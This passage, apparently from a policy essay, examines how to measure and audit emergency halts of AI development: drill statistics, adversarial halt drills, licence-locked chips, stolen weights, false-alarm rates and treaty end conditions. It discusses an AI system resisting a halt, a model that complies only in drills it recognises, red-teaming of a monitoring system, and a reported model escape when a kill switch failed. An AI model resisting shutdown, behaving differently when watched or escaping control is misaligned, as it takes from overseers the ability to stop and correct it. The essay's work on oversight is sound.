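England's ambulance services handled 829,675 incidents in July 2026, and Thailand logged 1,435 health events in 18 months. The public record for 2026 contains only a handful of AI halts, so statistics are much less useful for finding false records.

Suppose 10% of honestly recorded halt times fall in the last few minutes before the limit. If an auditor found 400 such times in 2,000 records, twice the expected number, chance could not plausibly explain it. In 20 drills, twice the expected number is only four, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time.

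The sensible response is to audit every drill. If a company falsified two results out of 40, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 44% chance of finding at least one of them. Reaching 90% would take 27 checks, so the auditor might as well check all 40. A full audit would protect the drill records, but there is no good substitute for experience of real emergencies. It would help a little if companies published near misses, in which staff came close to ordering a halt.

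### Resistance and copied weights

Of the four precedents, only nuclear safeguards assume that the inspected party may be cheating. A virus cannot plan against the people responding to it, and the staff of a nuclear plant want to prevent a meltdown as much as the regulator does. A halt order could meet resistance from a developer's lawyers, a government that refuses entry, or the AI system itself, and a drill in which everyone cooperates would not test whether the halt mechanism can overcome that resistance.

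Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop an AI system designed to evade them. MuleSoft claims that its kill switch works even on an agent that tries to evade it, but buyers should want that claim tested. The best available test is an adversarial drill, in which a hired team tries to keep a harmless model running while the company's staff try to stop it. METR did something similar when it spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

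In such a drill, people may not think of the methods that a more capable system would use, and a model that could distinguish a drill from a real order might comply only in the drill. Nobody has a reliable remedy for either problem.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. If a company or government resisted a halt, an authority could stop its chips by not renewing the licence. If licences lasted seven days and the halt order came at a random moment, chips would stop after three and a half days on average and seven at most. Shorter licences would make the halt faster, but a technical fault at the licensing authority would also shut down harmless services sooner. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering, and that every country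 with access to advanced chips would need to take part.

Copied weights are an even harder problem because they do not expire, whereas an outbreak usually ends as patients recover or die. If someone stole a copy before the order, the score should report the time-to-halt as open-ended and list every known or suspected copy beyond the order's reach. No known method can recall those copies, so the only real protection is good security beforehand.

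### Failures that leave no time to record

If nobody recognises an emergency, there is no detection time to score. Two teams could estimate how many emergencies a company misses by searching the same logs separately, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose the first team finds 20 incidents, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's incidents, which suggests that it found about two thirds of all incidents, and that the total is about 30. The teams found 25 between them, leaving about five undiscovered. The true number undiscovered is probably higher, because incidents that are conspicuous to one team tend to be conspicuous to the other.

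Time-to-halt also can't be measured when nobody orders a halt, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. Companies should therefore log every time someone considers a halt and decides against it, and outside reviewers should examine a random sample of these decisions. The log won't help if managers avoid putting the question in writing. It is also hard to see how any drill could show whether a president would halt the country's leading AI company a week before an election.

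A fast halt can also be a mistake. Suppose ten of 1,000 severe alerts are real, and responders judge 95% of both real and false alerts correctly. On average, they would order 9.5 halts for real emergencies and 49.5 for false alarms, so about five in six halts would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable if each halt is short and causes little disruption, but the public should know what share of halts are unnecessary.

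The remedy is to publish two accuracy scores alongside response times, one for missed emergencies and one for unnecessary halts. Reviewers should judge each decision by what staff knew at the time, since a halt can be reasonable even if the alarm proves false. Reviewers may disagree, as the June dispute over Anthropic's models showed, and no score can determine how much risk justifies a halt.

Targets can shift harm to where nobody is measuring it. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. An AI halt could similarly push training to a subsidiary, a rival or another country.

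To detect training that moves elsewhere during a halt, an authority would have to measure the total computing power used for frontier training before the halt and for months afterward, including at developers that the order doesn't cover. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a check in the first few weeks could miss activity that moved to a new site. If the work moves to a country that shares no data, there is no complete remedy.

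A halt may also fail to last. If a company stops within an hour but resumes ten days into a 90-day order, its time-to-halt is excellent, but it complied for only 11% of the period. A duration measure would include that share and whether the activity was still stopped after 7, 30 and 90 days.

### When a halt should end

A duration measure also needs a rule for when the halt should end. Finke reviewed treaties on weapons, climate change and the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave.

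Finke analyzes a long-term cap on computing power for training, which countries would raise in steps, so the analysis applies only partly to an emergency halt. Finke rates several conditions for relaxing the cap by how accurately each reflects the risk and how easily outsiders could verify it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit expires | Low | High | Developers can prepare to expand as soon as it ends |
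| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | Other countries may reject its reasons, as they did when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the cap could stage an incident |
| A global AI project begins | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required could refuse to join |
| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |

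The most accurate condition is also the hardest to define, so Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose detailed conditions. If governments can't agree on these conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal to match the time needed for the fastest data centre construction. If a country outside the agreement began building, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. But a member could also use the notice period to prepare a large training run. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations about 29 days after leaving, so the other members would have roughly five months' warning.

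A bigger worry is that governments may disagree after five years. Finke's plan would require them to agree to an extension, so a deadlock would seem to end the cap even if the danger remained. Under the opposite rule, one government could keep the cap in place forever. Ending the cap too early seems worse if the danger is as great as Finke assumes, but governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can't end.

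The conditions for restarting after an emergency halt at one company can be simpler. The company should have found the cause, an outside body should have tested the fix, and staff should have passed a new halt drill. The regulator could face a deadline for reviewing this evidence, but there should be no target time for restarting, because that would reward a company for switching a model back on before the fix worked.

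### False confidence

Some people will object that a good drill score could make AI development more dangerous. A company that passed 19 of 20 drills might approve a riskier experiment because it trusted its ability to stop. Suppose staff have a 50% chance of recognising an emergency in time, a 70% chance of then ordering a halt, and a 95% chance of carrying it out within the limit. The chance that all three happen is only 33%. Raising the last figure to 99% would improve the drill score but increase the overall chance only to 35%.

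The English experience supports part of this objection. In 2004–05, official figures showed that hospitals dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported being seen that quickly. Bevan and Hood point out that when a target appears to have been met, officials can't tell whether all is well, the organisation has neglected something else, it has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it has manipulated the data.

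Supporters of measurement can reply that without it nobody learns which step is slow. They can point out that two years earlier, only 69% of patients in the same survey had reported waiting under four hours, so the service had apparently improved even though the official figure was too high. Wales and Scotland also adopted the eight-minute ambulance target but did not publicly rank their services, and their crews reached fewer than 60% of life-threatening calls in time. Wales responded by lowering its target to 65% and then to 60%. Altered times in England could explain at most 6% of performance, too little to account for the gap with England, although reclassified calls might explain some of the rest.

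The reply is the stronger argument, provided that companies use the scores to find faults and not to justify taking more risk. A regulator could insist on this by requiring the same safeguards for a dangerous experiment however well the company did in its drills. It could also require every published score to come with a list of the steps the drills left out.

People could also be falsely confident in a halt mechanism that no one had measured. OpenAI had a kill switch in September 2026, but it failed when a model escaped. A drill might have revealed the fault beforehand.
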